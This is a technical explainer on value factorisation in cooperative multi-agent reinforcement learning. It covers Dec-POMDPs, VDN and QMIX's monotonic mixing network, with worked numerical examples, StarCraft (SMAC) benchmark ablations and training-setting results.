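# Value factorisation for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning under partial observability: QMIX and its limits when agents must communicate

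## Teams whose members see different things

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several decision-makers, or agents, by trial and error to maximise a reward they all share. The agents may be robots or drones, and each often has to act on its own sensors because a link to the others is slow, expensive or unavailable. Value factorisation is a family of methods for training such teams. During training, a function called the mixer combines one value per agent into a value for the whole team. After training, each agent acts alone. QMIX, introduced in 2018, is the best-known of these methods.

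A small battle in the strategy game StarCraft II has most of the features that make the problem hard. It is one of the 14 scenarios in SMAC, a benchmark that Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019). Five marines (soldiers with rifles), each controlled by a separate learning agent, fight six marines controlled by the game's scripted AI. Each agent's marine can see units up to a distance of nine and shoot enemies up to a distance of six. According to *SMACv2* (2022), the paper on the benchmark's successor, the units have no explicit means of communication at test time. Because the five marines are outnumbered, they have to concentrate their shots on one enemy at a time while avoiding overkill, which means firing at an enemy that is about to die anyway.

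### The fight as a Dec-POMDP

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Its state, s, is a complete description of the fight at one moment. In SMAC the state holds the position and health of all eleven marines, the time before each allied marine can fire again, and every agent's last action. No marine has access to the full state during a fight.

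At each time step, marine i receives an observation containing the distance, relative position and health of each unit within its sight range, the last actions of the teammates it can see, and some information about the nearby terrain. A teammate that walks out of range disappears from the observation just as a dead one does. The marine may act only on its history, τ_i, which contains everything it has observed and done so far in the episode.

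Each marine then picks one of 12 actions. It can move in four directions, stop, or attack one of six enemies, and dead marines can only choose "no-op". The five choices together make up the joint action **u** = (u_1, …, u_5). The next state is drawn from the distribution P(s′ | s, **u**), which depends only on the current state and the joint action. This is what "Markov" in the name refers to.

After each step the team receives a single reward, r(s, **u**). SMAC's default reward grows with the damage the team deals and the enemies it kills, and adds a bonus for winning. A marine that hid in a corner gets the same reward as the one that fired the killing shot, so the agents cannot tell from the reward alone who earned it. The team's goal is to maximise the expected value of the return, r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for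 less. Samvelyan and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

A solution is a set of policies, one per marine, that each map τ_i to an action. Amato (2026) notes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that at least one optimal set is always deterministic, so in principle the marines can perform optimally without acting at random after training.

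### Learning what an action is worth

It is easiest to begin with one agent that has no teammates and sees the whole state. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, u) of the return the agent can expect if it takes action u in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. After every step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, u) ← Q(s, u) + α [ r + γ max_u′ Q(s′, u′) − Q(s, u) ]

The expression r + γ max_u′ Q(s′, u′) is the temporal-difference target, which adds the reward just received to the learner's current estimate of later rewards, discounted by γ. Subtracting the old estimate from the target gives the temporal-difference error. Suppose the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, and the best action in the next state has an estimate of 5. With γ = 0.99, the target is 5.95 and the error is 1.95, so a learning rate α of 0.1 moves the estimate to 4.195. For a single agent that observes the full state,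 the estimates converge to the true values, provided the agent explores enough and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

A fight has far too many states for a table, so a neural network with parameters θ estimates the values. Training reduces the squared error (y − Q(s, u; θ))², where y is the target. If y were also computed with θ, every update would change the target, so deep Q-learning computes y with a target network, an older copy of the parameters that is refreshed only periodically. It also stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Consecutive moments of a fight are very similar, and random sampling breaks up these runs of similar data. The buffer also lets the learner use each fight more than once.

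At test time the agent is greedy, taking the action with the highest estimate. During training, a greedy agent might never find out that it had underrated some other action, so it usually follows ε-greedy exploration, acting at random with probability ε and greedily otherwise. Samvelyan and colleagues lower ε from 1.0 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps, and each marine draws its random actions independently. Even at 0.05, at least one of five living marines draws a random action on about 23% of steps.

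Agents with limited sight cannot base their estimates on the full state, and a marine that reacts only to its latest observation has no record of an enemy that has stepped out of range. Q-learning can use an agent's history of observations and actions in place of the state, but histories get longer at every step and hardly ever repeat, so learning about each one separately is impractical. A recurrent neural network instead carries a fixed-size vector, the hidden state, from step to step and updates it with each new observation and the agent's own last action. The SMAC agents use a hidden state of 64 numbers and compute one estimate per action from it. In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) explain that the network needs the last action as an input because it cannot work out which action the agent took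 under random exploration. Training has to replay stored episodes in order because the hidden state at step 40 depends on the 39 steps before it.

How much memory helps varies from fight to fight. Samvelyan and colleagues trained QMIX with and without the recurrent layer on two scenarios. The agents did not need it in an even match between two identical groups of eight units. It was crucial in the other scenario, where three Stalkers must alternate between retreating from five Zealots and shooting at them for at least 100 steps. Amato warns that, in general, policies without memory can be arbitrarily worse than policies with it.

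### Five learners at once

One could treat the whole team as a single agent whose action is **u**. This is feasible where fast links exist, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the full game of StarCraft II, commanded all its units centrally. One difficulty is the number of joint actions. Five marines with 12 actions each have 12⁵ = 248,832, and a straightforward learner would need a value for each and would have to find the largest at every update. One value per marine per action would make only 60 values. The rules exclude some combinations, since a living marine cannot choose no-op, but 11 actions each still leave 161,051. In SMAC's battle of 27 marines against 30, each marine has 36 actions, which gives 972 individual values but roughly 10⁴² joint actions.

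Amato describes systems that choose actions one agent at a time, each choice taking the earlier ones into account, so computation grows with the sum of the agents' action counts instead of their product. But such a controller still needs all five histories during the fight, and each marine has only its own.

Independent Q-learning goes to the other extreme. Each marine runs the Q-learning update by itself, with τ_i in place of the state and the team's reward as its own, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. This needs only the 60 values, and the trained agents can act alone by construction. However, marine 1's estimate for "attack enemy 3" is an average over what its teammates were doing when it tried that action. If they kept their behaviour fixed, marine 1 would face an ordinary single-agent problem with hidden information. But they are learning too. Early on they fire at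 random, and a shot at enemy 3 achieves little. Later they may have learned to attack enemy 3 together, and the same shot in the same situation helps to kill it. Later still the shot may be unnecessary because the teammates already do enough damage. The value of the action therefore keeps changing as the teammates learn, and as Rashid and colleagues note, independent Q-learning has no convergence guarantee even with unlimited exploration.

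The replay buffer adds to the problem because it holds episodes from before the teammates changed their behaviour. Some early work on independent deep learners got better results without the buffer. Amato attributes this to the agents drawing different samples from separate buffers, so that they no longer learn from the same events, and describes a simple fix in which all agents sample the same episodes and time steps.

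Even accurate individual values would not always let agents coordinate. Suppose two marines face two identical enemies, and the team does well if both shoot the same one and badly if they split. Each marine then assigns the same value to both targets and cannot tell from these values which one the other marine will choose.

In practice the method does better than this list suggests. Rashid and colleagues call it a surprisingly strong baseline, and in one SMAC scenario with 24 units on each side, it easily found a winning strategy while every other method they tried struggled. But it did poorly on four of the benchmark's five easy scenarios, while QMIX won more than 95% of its test fights on all five. How much the moving target hurts the method therefore depends a good deal on the scenario.

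### Training together, acting apart

Most teams of this kind learn in a simulator, which can reveal everything. Centralised training with decentralised execution takes advantage of this by letting learning use the true state, all five marines' histories and actions, and any exchange of network parameters. After training, each marine acts only on its own history. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined the idea, and he counts as centralised training any use of information that the agents will lack at execution.

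If every marine could see the full state, moving from training to execution would be trivial. Training would find the best joint action for each state, and each marine would carry out its own part. But when each marine sees only part of the state, the best central plan may have marine 3 retreat because of an enemy that only marine 1 can see, and marine 3 cannot tell on its own when to retreat.

Value factorisation uses the state and everyone's data only to compute the team value, Q_tot. The error in Q_tot trains all five agent networks together, but marine i's own network takes only τ_i as input. Each marine's preferred action must also be its part of the joint action with the highest Q_tot, a condition called individual-global-max (IGM).

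No method of this sort is guaranteed to find the best team policy, and a complexity result helps explain why. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete with as few as two agents, as long as the horizon (the number of steps) is smaller than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions can be written down and checked in at most exponential time. Since P and NEXP are known to differ, no algorithm can solve all Dec-POMDPs in polynomial time. If EXP and NEXP also differ, as most theorists believe, the worst cases take longer than exponential time. With a single agent, the problem is P-complete if the agent sees the full state and PSPACE-complete if it sees only part of it.

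Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. Each agent sees a random square of an enormous board and must name a tile for it without knowing which square the other agent sees. The pair avoids a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to the same valid tiling. To avoid the penalty for every pair of squares, the agents' policies must together define a valid tiling of the whole board, and deciding whether one exists is known to be NEXP-complete.

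Amato illustrates how quickly the number of policies grows. Two agents that each have two actions and two possible observations have 15 possible observation histories each over four steps, so each agent has 2¹⁵ policies and the pair has 2³⁰, about a billion. A fifth step raises the pair's total to 2⁶². The number of policies is only part of the difficulty, because a central controller who saw both agents' observations would have even more to choose from. That controller could work backwards from the last step and choose the best joint action for each joint history separately. Agents that see only their own observations cannot do this, because the best action for one depends on what the other would do in every situation the other might currently be in.

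The theorem rules out a fast method that solves every Dec-POMDP exactly, but it does not establish whether any particular task, such as five marines against six, is hard. Goldman and Zilberstein (2008), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, report that the problem is only NP-complete when no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they observe, and the agents' observations together determine the state. Marines who share a battlefield do not meet those conditions.

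Amato knows of no multi-agent learning algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best team policy under partial observability, so people train a team and then measure how well it performs. A poor score alone does not identify the cause, and with value factorisation two possible causes need different repairs. The mixer may be unable to rank joint actions correctly, however long training lasts. Or an agent's history may lack a fact on which its best action depends, and a better mixer will not supply that fact.

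## Splitting the team's value into one value per agent

To tell a failing mixer from missing information, one first has to know what the mixer has to achieve. Call marine i's own value for an action its utility, Q_i(τ_i, u_i). In symbols, the IGM condition is then:

argmax_**u** Q_tot(**τ**, **u**) = ( argmax_{u_1} Q_1(τ_1, u_1), …, argmax_{u_n} Q_n(τ_n, u_n) )

Here **τ** is the list of all agents' histories, and argmax means the action (or joint action) at which a function is largest. Amato credits the formal statement to a 2019 paper by Son and colleagues. He notes that the definition covers one joint history at a time and should ideally hold for every joint history, or at least for those the team visits.

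The condition is easy to meet at a single joint history. If each agent has a utility of 1 for its part of the best joint action and 0 for everything else, the agents' individual choices together form that joint action. The condition is harder to meet across joint histories because marine 3's utilities depend only on τ_3 and cannot change with what marine 1 sees. The same utilities must work for every joint history in which marine 3 has the history τ_3.

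IGM also makes training practical, because the learner no longer has to search all 248,832 joint actions for the maximum in the temporal-difference target. It finds the highest of the 12 utilities for each of the five marines, then evaluates Q_tot once at the resulting joint action. The computation grows linearly with the number of agents, whereas an exhaustive search grows exponentially. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) points out that the same saving helps a single agent whose action has many components, even though that agent doesn't need decentralised execution.

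IGM ensures only that the agents' individual choices together form the joint action with the highest Q_tot. It doesn't make Q_tot correct, so if the wrong joint action has the highest value, the agents will still carry it out.

### Adding the utilities

The simplest mixer that satisfies IGM is a sum. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, proposed

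Q_tot(**τ**, **u**) = Q_1(τ_1, u_1) + … + Q_n(τ_n, u_n)

and the method goes by the initials VDN. Each term contains only one agent's action, so choosing the largest value of every term separately gives the largest sum. The target is r + γ Σ_i max Q_i(τ_i′, u_i′), and the learner trains only the whole sum to match it.

The individual terms therefore do not estimate expected returns. Adding 5 to all of marine 1's utilities and subtracting 5 from all of marine 2's changes neither the team value nor any marine's choice. This is why Rashid and colleagues say that each term is strictly a utility, not a value.

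Sunehag and colleagues built VDN to fix what they called the lazy agent problem. When they trained a single learner to control two agents, it settled on policies in which one agent did all the work. Once the first agent has learned something useful, the second agent's random exploration mostly gets in its way and lowers the team's reward, so the learner comes to favour policies in which the second agent does as little as possible. Their example is a two-player football team rewarded only for goals. If one player scores more often, a shot by the other lowers the result on average, and the weaker player learns not to shoot.

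Independent learners have a different problem, because each one is rewarded for what its teammates do. In one of the test games, Fetch, two agents carry items across a map, and the team earns 3 points for a pick-up and 5 for a drop-off. Each agent sees only two squares to either side and four squares ahead. When agent 2 delivers an item out of agent 1's sight, agent 1 also receives 5 points, whatever it was doing. If agent 1 learns independently, it has to include those points in its own value estimates. If the team's value is a sum of the agents' utilities, agent 2's utility can account for the delivery, because agent 2's history predicts it and agent 1's does not. The utilities learned in Fetch separated in roughly this way, with each one rising mostly before its own agent's pick-ups and drop-offs.

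The other two games were Switch, in which agents have to pass each other in narrow corridors, and Checkers. In Checkers, an apple is worth 10 points if the first agent eats it and 1 if the second does. Lemons subtract the same amounts, so the second agent should clear the lemons and leave the apples to the first. The games had different maps, making seven tasks in all, and Sunehag and colleagues ran each method ten times on each task. The versions with a sum did much better than both the independent learners and the single learner over joint actions.

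VDN did not fully solve the lazy agent problem. On the Fetch map with one corridor, it still produced a lazy agent when each agent had a separate network. The agents learned the task perfectly when they shared one set of network weights and each received a label for its role, so some of the improvement should be credited to the shared weights rather than the sum. Sharing weights caused problems in Checkers, however, where one agent's rewards were ten times the other's. The experiments also used only small two-agent games, and Sunehag and colleagues left larger teams to future work.

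### What the sum computes

It is possible to work out exactly which utilities a sum converges to in a simple case. Take a game that lasts one step and pays r(u_1, u_2), and let the two agents choose their actions independently of each other during training. The learner looks for the utilities that make the average of

( r(u_1, u_2) − Q_1(u_1) − Q_2(u_2) )²

as small as possible. Hold Q_2 fixed and look at a single entry, Q_1(a). It matters only when agent 1 plays a, and the one number that best fits a collection of targets is their mean, so

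Q_1(a) = E[ r(a, u_2) ] − E[ Q_2(u_2) ]

Agent 2 chooses independently, so the last term is the same for every a. Agent 1's utility for an action is the average payoff of that action over whatever agent 2 does, up to a constant. The same holds for agent 2. Averaging the equation over agent 1's actions shows that the two mean utilities add up to the mean payoff, r̄, and this gives the team value:

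Q_tot(a, b) = E[ r(a, u_2) ] + E[ r(u_1, b) ] − r̄

An independent Q-learner in the same game also learns the average payoff of each action. So in a one-step game with this kind of data, VDN ranks each agent's actions as independent learning does, and both methods give a low value to an action that has a high payoff only when a teammate joins in. The sum can only have an advantage in games with more than one step, where the learner uses the size of Q_tot as well as the ranking.

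Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, proved the general version, in which the temporal-difference target y takes the place of the payoff. When all n agents see the state s, one round of fitting gives

Q_i(s, u_i) = E[ y | s, u_i ] − ((n − 1)/n) E[ y | s ] + w_i(s)

where the w_i are arbitrary numbers that add up to zero. They are the same free constants as the 5 moved from one marine to another above. The first term is the average outcome when agent i takes this action, and the second is a baseline, the average outcome of whatever the agents were doing when the learner collected the data. Agent i gets credit for the difference its own action makes. Researchers had long designed rewards like this by hand and called them difference rewards, and Wang and colleagues showed that the sum produces them without anyone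 asking for it.

The formula differs from difference rewards only in the factor (n − 1)/n. If every joint action of five marines is worth 10, difference rewards give each marine 0, whereas the formula gives each marine 10 − (4/5) × 10 = 2. The five shares add up to 10, the value that the learner has to carry back to earlier steps.

The formula assumes that agents choose independently in the data and that each agent's observation reveals the full state, which removes partial observability. Wang and colleagues showed that without either one, a single round of fitting is as hard as a general least-squares problem with no known formula for its solution. They argue that SMAC comes close to meeting the second assumption because living units can see nearly all of their teammates.

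They also proved that VDN's training can diverge. Their example has two agents, two actions and two states. In the first state, the team earns 1 if both agents choose action 1 and nothing otherwise. It stays in that state unless both choose action 2, which sends it to a dead end that pays nothing ever again. With γ = 0.99 the first state is really worth 100. Let V be the current estimate of its value, and let the estimate for the dead end be zero. The targets for the four joint actions are

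- 1 + γV when both choose action 1
- γV when they choose differently
- 0 when both choose action 2

If the data contain all four equally often, the formula above gives the first of these a fitted value of 0.75 + 1.25γV. The sum can get near the low value in one corner only by overshooting in the opposite corner. At γ = 0.99, each round replaces V with 0.75 + 1.2375V, which passes 100 and keeps growing. The same happens from any starting point whenever γ is above 4/5, as it nearly always is in practice.

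The remedy is to train on the agents' current behaviour while they act mostly greedily. The joint action they prefer then dominates the average, so the sum fits that action's value closely. Wang and colleagues proved that with a small enough ε and a unique best policy, at least one stable solution exists whose greedy actions are optimal. They did not prove that training will find it from an arbitrary starting point.

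They also considered a mixer that can represent every team value compatible with IGM. Such a mixer can match any set of targets exactly, so its estimates don't overshoot them, and training converges to the optimal values from any data that cover all joint actions. This result assumes that every agent can read the full state from its observation. In their experiments on fixed SMAC data sets, with the full state added to every observation, VDN did poorly, while QTRAN and QPLEX, two methods aimed at this larger class, did well. Their theory does not cover mixers between a plain sum and the full IGM class, such as QMIX.

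### From a sum to any monotonic function

IGM does not require the mixer to be a sum. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) observed in *QMIX* that with any monotonic mixer, meaning ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i, the agents' individually greedy actions still jointly maximise Q_tot. For a sum, this derivative is always 1.

The proof is short. Write Q_tot = f(Q_1, …, Q_n), and let u_i* be agent i's best action by its own utility. Start from any joint action **u** and switch the agents to their best actions one at a time:

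f( Q_1(u_1), Q_2(u_2), …, Q_n(u_n) )
≤ f( Q_1(u_1*), Q_2(u_2), …, Q_n(u_n) )
≤ …
≤ f( Q_1(u_1*), Q_2(u_2*), …, Q_n(u_n*) )

Each switch raises one input of f or leaves it unchanged, and does not affect the others. Since f never decreases when an input increases, no switch can lower the team value. So no joint action has a higher team value than the one in which every agent takes its own highest-valued action.

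The function f may also depend on the true state in any way, because the state is the same on every line. QMIX relies on this by using a neural network for f whose weights change with the state.

If f is flat in places, joint actions other than combinations of the agents' individually best actions can tie for the highest value. When they do, the two sides of the IGM equation are not strictly equal. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore states IGM as a subset relation, in which every combination of individually best actions must be among the best joint actions. The proof establishes this relation, which is all the agents need.

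Payoffs can satisfy IGM even when no monotonic mixer can reproduce them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites an example with three actions per agent. Monotonicity is a convenient way to guarantee IGM, but it limits the value functions a mixer can represent. It is still unclear whether the guarantee is necessary. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) drops the constraint, on the hypothesis that training with nearly greedy exploration will lead to solutions that satisfy IGM anyway.

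### The two-step game

Rashid and colleagues designed a small game to show the benefit of the extra freedom. At the first step, agent 1 chooses whether the pair will play game A or game B next, and agent 2's action has no effect. Game A pays 7 whatever the agents do. Game B pays 0 when both agents choose action A, 1 when they choose different actions, and 8 when both choose action B. The best plan is for agent 1 to pick game B and for both agents then to choose action B. This does not require clever coordination, since in game B action B is better for each agent whatever the other does.

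Can a sum represent the payoffs 0, 1, 1, 8? In any table made by adding one number per row to one number per column, the two diagonals have the same total. Here one diagonal adds up to 8 and the other to 2, so the answer is no. When the data contain all four joint actions equally often, the average payoff is 0.5 for action A, 4.5 for action B, and 2.5 overall. The formula for the sum then gives

- both play A: 0.5 + 0.5 − 2.5 = −1.5
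- they play differently: 0.5 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 2.5
- both play B: 4.5 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 6.5

Every entry is off by 1.5. The ranking is still right, so two VDN agents in this game would both play B and receive 8. But agent 1 chooses between the two games one step earlier by comparing their largest learned team values, 7 and 6.5, so it picks the other game, which guarantees 7.

A monotonic mixer can represent the payoffs exactly. If each agent's utility is 0 for A and 1 for B, and x is the sum of the two utilities, the mixer must return 0 at x = 0, 1 at x = 1 and 8 at x = 2. The function x + 6·max(0, x − 1) does this and never decreases. For the other game, a mixer that always returns 7 is enough.

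Rashid and colleagues trained both methods on this game for 5,000 episodes with every action chosen at random. Both agents saw the full state, so missing information did not affect the result. With γ = 0.99, the values at the first step should be 0.99 times the best value of the game that follows.

| | True value | Sum, by the formula | VDN, learned | QMIX, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second game, both play A | 0 | −1.5 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
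| Second game, A and B | 1 | 2.5 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| Second game, B and A | 1 | 2.5 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| Second game, both play B | 8 | 6.5 | 6.51 | 8.00 |
| First step, choose the sure 7 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.94 | 6.93 |
| First step, choose the second game | 7.92 | 6.44 | 6.35 | 7.92 |

VDN's learned values are close to those the formula gives, and QMIX's match the true values to two decimals. In the final test, QMIX earned 8, while VDN and independent Q-learning each earned 7. The independent Q-learning agents valued A and B in the second game at about 0.50 and 4.50, the plain averages calculated above. An independent learner therefore values the second game at about 4.5, further from the true 8 than VDN's 6.5. This closer estimate is the advantage of VDN's sum in multi-step problems.

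Rashid and colleagues also tested three variants to find out which part of QMIX produced the gain. A sum with state-dependent weights and a plain sum with an added state-dependent term both earned 7. A nonlinear monotonic mixer without state information earned 8, so the gain in this game came from the nonlinearity.

Rashid and colleagues chose random exploration so that every outcome would appear in the data and the only remaining limit would be what each mixer can represent. This also makes the task harder for VDN than ordinary training would. If each agent plays B with probability p in the second game, the formula gives a fitted value of 2 + 12p − 6p² when both play B. This is 6.5 at p = 0.5 and passes 7 at about p = 0.59. Under ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.05, each agent would play B about 97.5% of the time, and the fitted value would be 7.996. Two VDN agents trained on such data should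 choose the second game and earn 8. The experiment therefore establishes a limit on what a sum can represent, but it does not show that VDN would fail at this game in normal use.

Hand-picked payoffs can favour one method, so Rashid and colleagues also compared QMIX and VDN on one-step games with random payoffs. They used teams of two, three and four agents with two, three or four actions each, with ten runs for each size and again with fully random exploration. The best joint action always had a payoff of 10, and the other payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10. They measured how close the largest learned team value came to 10, because that maximum is the only learned quantity that enters the temporal-difference target. QMIX came significantly closer than VDN.

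QMIX cannot represent most of these games exactly either. With two agents and two actions each, a monotonic mixer can reproduce the payoffs only if the lowest payoff comes when both agents switch away from the best joint action, which happens in one random game out of three. QMIX still estimated the maximum better. But a good estimate of the maximum does not guarantee that the agents pick the joint action with that payoff, and this experiment did not measure which action they picked.

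## Building and training QMIX

The IGM proof holds for any function that never falls when a utility rises. QMIX builds such a function with three kinds of neural network. An agent network computes the utilities, a mixing network combines them, and hypernetworks take the true state and output the mixing network's weights.

### The agent network

Each marine's utilities come from the recurrent network described earlier, which takes the marine's current observation and last action. In SMAC, one fully connected layer processes these inputs, a gated recurrent unit updates the hidden state, and a second fully connected layer outputs one utility per action. The game supplies a mask of the actions possible at that moment, and the marine chooses only among those.

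Rashid and colleagues give all five marines the same weights to speed up learning, since one network then learns from every marine's experience. Two marines with the same inputs would always act the same way, so each input also contains the agent's identity, a list of five entries with a 1 in that agent's place and 0 elsewhere. This lets marines learn different roles. Marines with shared weights still don't share information during a fight, because each runs its own copy of the network on its own history.

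### The mixer and its hypernetworks

The mixer is a small network with one hidden layer of 32 units. Write **q** for the list of utilities of the actions that the agents chose. The mixer computes

**h** = ELU( W₁(s) **q** + **b**₁(s) )

Q_tot = **w**₂(s) · **h** + b₂(s)

Every entry of W₁ and **w**₂ is zero or positive, so raising one utility cannot lower the input of any hidden unit. ELU is increasing, and the second layer sums the hidden units with non-negative weights, so Q_tot cannot fall either. The biases **b**₁ and b₂ may have either sign, because adding a constant cannot make Q_tot fall when a utility rises. With enough hidden units, a network of this form can approximate any monotonic function as closely as desired.

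ELU, the exponential linear unit, leaves a positive number x unchanged and turns a negative x into eˣ − 1. The more common ReLU turns every negative x into 0, which causes a problem with non-negative weights. Negative utilities stay negative after the weighting unless a bias raises them, so ReLU hidden units would output 0 with a slope of 0, and no error signal would reach the agent networks. The slope of ELU shrinks for very negative inputs but never reaches zero.

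A separate hypernetwork produces the weights of each layer. It passes the state through 64 hidden units and outputs a list of numbers. In the 2018 version, Rashid and colleagues used a single linear layer instead. The code takes the absolute values of these numbers to make the weights non-negative, then reshapes them into a matrix. Other hypernetworks produce the biases without the absolute value. For five marines, the hypernetworks output 225 numbers at every time step: 160 weights and 32 biases for the first layer, then 32 weights and one bias for the second.

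Hypernetworks let Q_tot depend on the state in any way while it stays monotonic in the utilities. Feeding the state straight into the mixer next to the utilities would be simpler, but Q_tot could then never fall when a state feature rose, so the mixer could not learn that an enemy's health is bad for the team. Processing the state first could flip the sign, but the state would still only shift the inputs of the hidden units. It could change how much a utility affects Q_tot only indirectly, through the curve of the ELU.

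### One forward pass with numbers

Take two marines that can each retreat or attack, and a mixer with two hidden units instead of 32. Marine 1's history gives it a utility of 1 for retreating and 2 for attacking. Marine 2's history gives it 1 for retreating and 0 for attacking. Suppose that these histories are possible in two different true states, X and Y, which the marines cannot tell apart. The hypernetworks can, and they output different weights:

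| | State X | State Y |
|---|---|---|
| Input of hidden unit 1 | 2Q_1 + 0.5Q_2 − 1 | 0.5Q_1 + 2Q_2 − 1 |
| Input of hidden unit 2 | Q_2 − 1 | Q_2 − 1 |
| Q_tot | h_1 + h_2 + 4 | h_1 + h_2 + 1 |

If marine 1 attacks and marine 2 retreats in state X, the utilities are 2 and 1. The hidden units receive 3.5 and 0, ELU leaves both unchanged, and Q_tot is 7.5. If marine 1 retreats and marine 2 attacks in state Y, the hidden units receive −0.5 and −1. ELU turns these into −0.39 and −0.63, and Q_tot is −0.03. The full set is:

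| Marine 1 | Marine 2 | Q_tot in X | Q_tot in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| retreat | retreat | 5.50 | 2.50 |
| retreat | attack | 4.37 | −0.03 |
| attack | retreat | **7.50** | **3.00** |
| attack | attack | 6.37 | 0.37 |

Switching marine 1 from retreating to attacking adds 2 to the team value in state X but at most 0.5 in state Y. Switching marine 2 from attacking to retreating adds 1.1 in X and about 2.6 in Y. The best joint action is still the same in both states, because non-negative weights cannot reverse a marine's ranking of its own actions.

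The absolute value guarantees this. Suppose the hypernetwork's raw output for marine 1's weight in state Y had been −0.5 and the mixer had used it unchanged. The team value would then be 1.5 if both marines retreated and 1.0 if marine 1 attacked while marine 2 retreated, so the best joint action would be for both to retreat. Marine 1 would still attack, because its own utilities are still 1 for retreating and 2 for attacking.

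The example also shows a problem with ReLU. When marine 1 retreats and marine 2 attacks in state Y, both hidden units have negative inputs, so with ReLU, training on that joint action would not change either marine's utilities, however wrong the team value was.

### The loss and the training loop

QMIX trains everything at once by reducing one squared error, summed over the time steps in a batch:

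L(θ) = Σ ( y − Q_tot(**τ**, **u**, s; θ) )²

y = r + γ max_**u′** Q_tot(**τ**′, **u′**, s′; θ⁻)

Here θ contains the parameters of the agent network and the hypernetworks. The mixer has no permanent weights of its own. θ⁻ is the older copy of the parameters that serves as the target network. In the SMAC experiments of Rashid and colleagues, training repeats these steps:

1. Play one episode. At each step, every marine updates its hidden state and picks an action by ε-greedy exploration. Store the states, observations, actions and rewards.
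2. Draw 32 episodes at random from the latest 5,000.
3. Run the agent network through each episode from its first step, and keep each marine's utility for the action it took.
4. At each time step, feed s to the hypernetworks and mix the five utilities into Q_tot.
5. Compute y. The current agent network picks each marine's best next action, and the older copy evaluates that joint action, with mixer weights computed from s′. This division of labour, called Double Q-learning, reduces the overestimates that a plain maximum produces.
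6. Change θ by one gradient step, using the RMSprop optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0005.
7. After every 200 episodes, copy θ into θ⁻.

Every 10,000 time steps, training pauses for 32 test fights in which the marines act greedily.

The mixer also determines how strongly an error in the team value affects each marine's utility. By the chain rule, the gradient for marine i's utility is proportional to (y − Q_tot) · ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i. In the example above, when marine 1 attacks and marine 2 retreats, ∂Q_tot/∂Q_1 and ∂Q_tot/∂Q_2 are 2 and 1.5 in state X, but 0.5 and 3 in state Y. The state therefore affects what the marines learn, since the same error gives marine 1's utility a gradient four times as large in X as in Y.

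After training, the agents act using only the agent network, without the mixer, hypernetworks, target network, replay buffer or access to the true state. In *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Baisero, Bhati and colleagues (2026) counted about 37,000 parameters in QMIX's mixing component on SMACv2 for teams of five and about 200,000 for teams of twenty. None of these parameters add computation during a fight. Training can also run with little communication, since the mixer needs only one utility from each agent and sends back only a gradient.

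### Which parts of the mixer help in StarCraft

In the two-step game, the mixer's nonlinearity accounted for the whole gain over summing the agents' values. Rashid and colleagues repeated the ablation on three SMAC scenarios and got a different result. In one scenario, each side had three Stalkers and five Zealots. In another, two Colossi faced 64 Zerglings. In the hardest, a mixed squad of ten faced twelve enemies.

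VDN with an added state-dependent term did better than plain VDN but worse than QMIX. QMIX with weights that ignored the state beat this improved VDN on the two harder scenarios but did very poorly on the even match, the easiest of the three. A mixer with a single linear layer and state-dependent weights matched QMIX on the even match but fell behind on the other two.

The mixers that QMIX learned were nearly linear despite the ELU. In the Colossus scenario, visible curvature appeared only near the end of a 53-step fight. Rashid and colleagues therefore tried a mixer with two linear layers and no ELU between them. It can represent exactly the same functions as the single linear layer, yet it recovered most of QMIX's advantage, and QMIX stayed slightly ahead only in the Colossus scenario. The extra layer seems to help mainly by letting gradient descent reduce the error faster. Most of QMIX's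 lead over VDN on these scenarios therefore comes from state-dependent weights that are easy to train, and little of it comes from representing team values that a weighted sum could not.

### Settings that changed the results

Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) found in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that other training settings also matter a great deal. Several later methods had reportedly beaten QMIX, but their code also differed from QMIX's in details unrelated to the mixer. Hu and colleagues measured the effects of such details on QMIX itself, typically with eight copies of the game running in parallel and five training runs per experiment.

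| Setting | Change | Effect on the test win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | RMSprop to Adam | up 100 points on corridor (6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings) |
| Targets | one-step to multi-step, Q(λ) | faster learning, but λ = 0.9 did harm |
| Replay buffer | 20,000 episodes to 5,000 | more stable learning |
| Parallel games | fewer, for the same amount of data | higher, but training took longer and was less stable |
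| Network width | 64 units to 256 | up 18 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z (8 units against 9) |
| Exploration | ε falls over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 | up 38 points on 6h_vs_8z (6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots) and 23 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z; learning collapsed at 1,000,000 |

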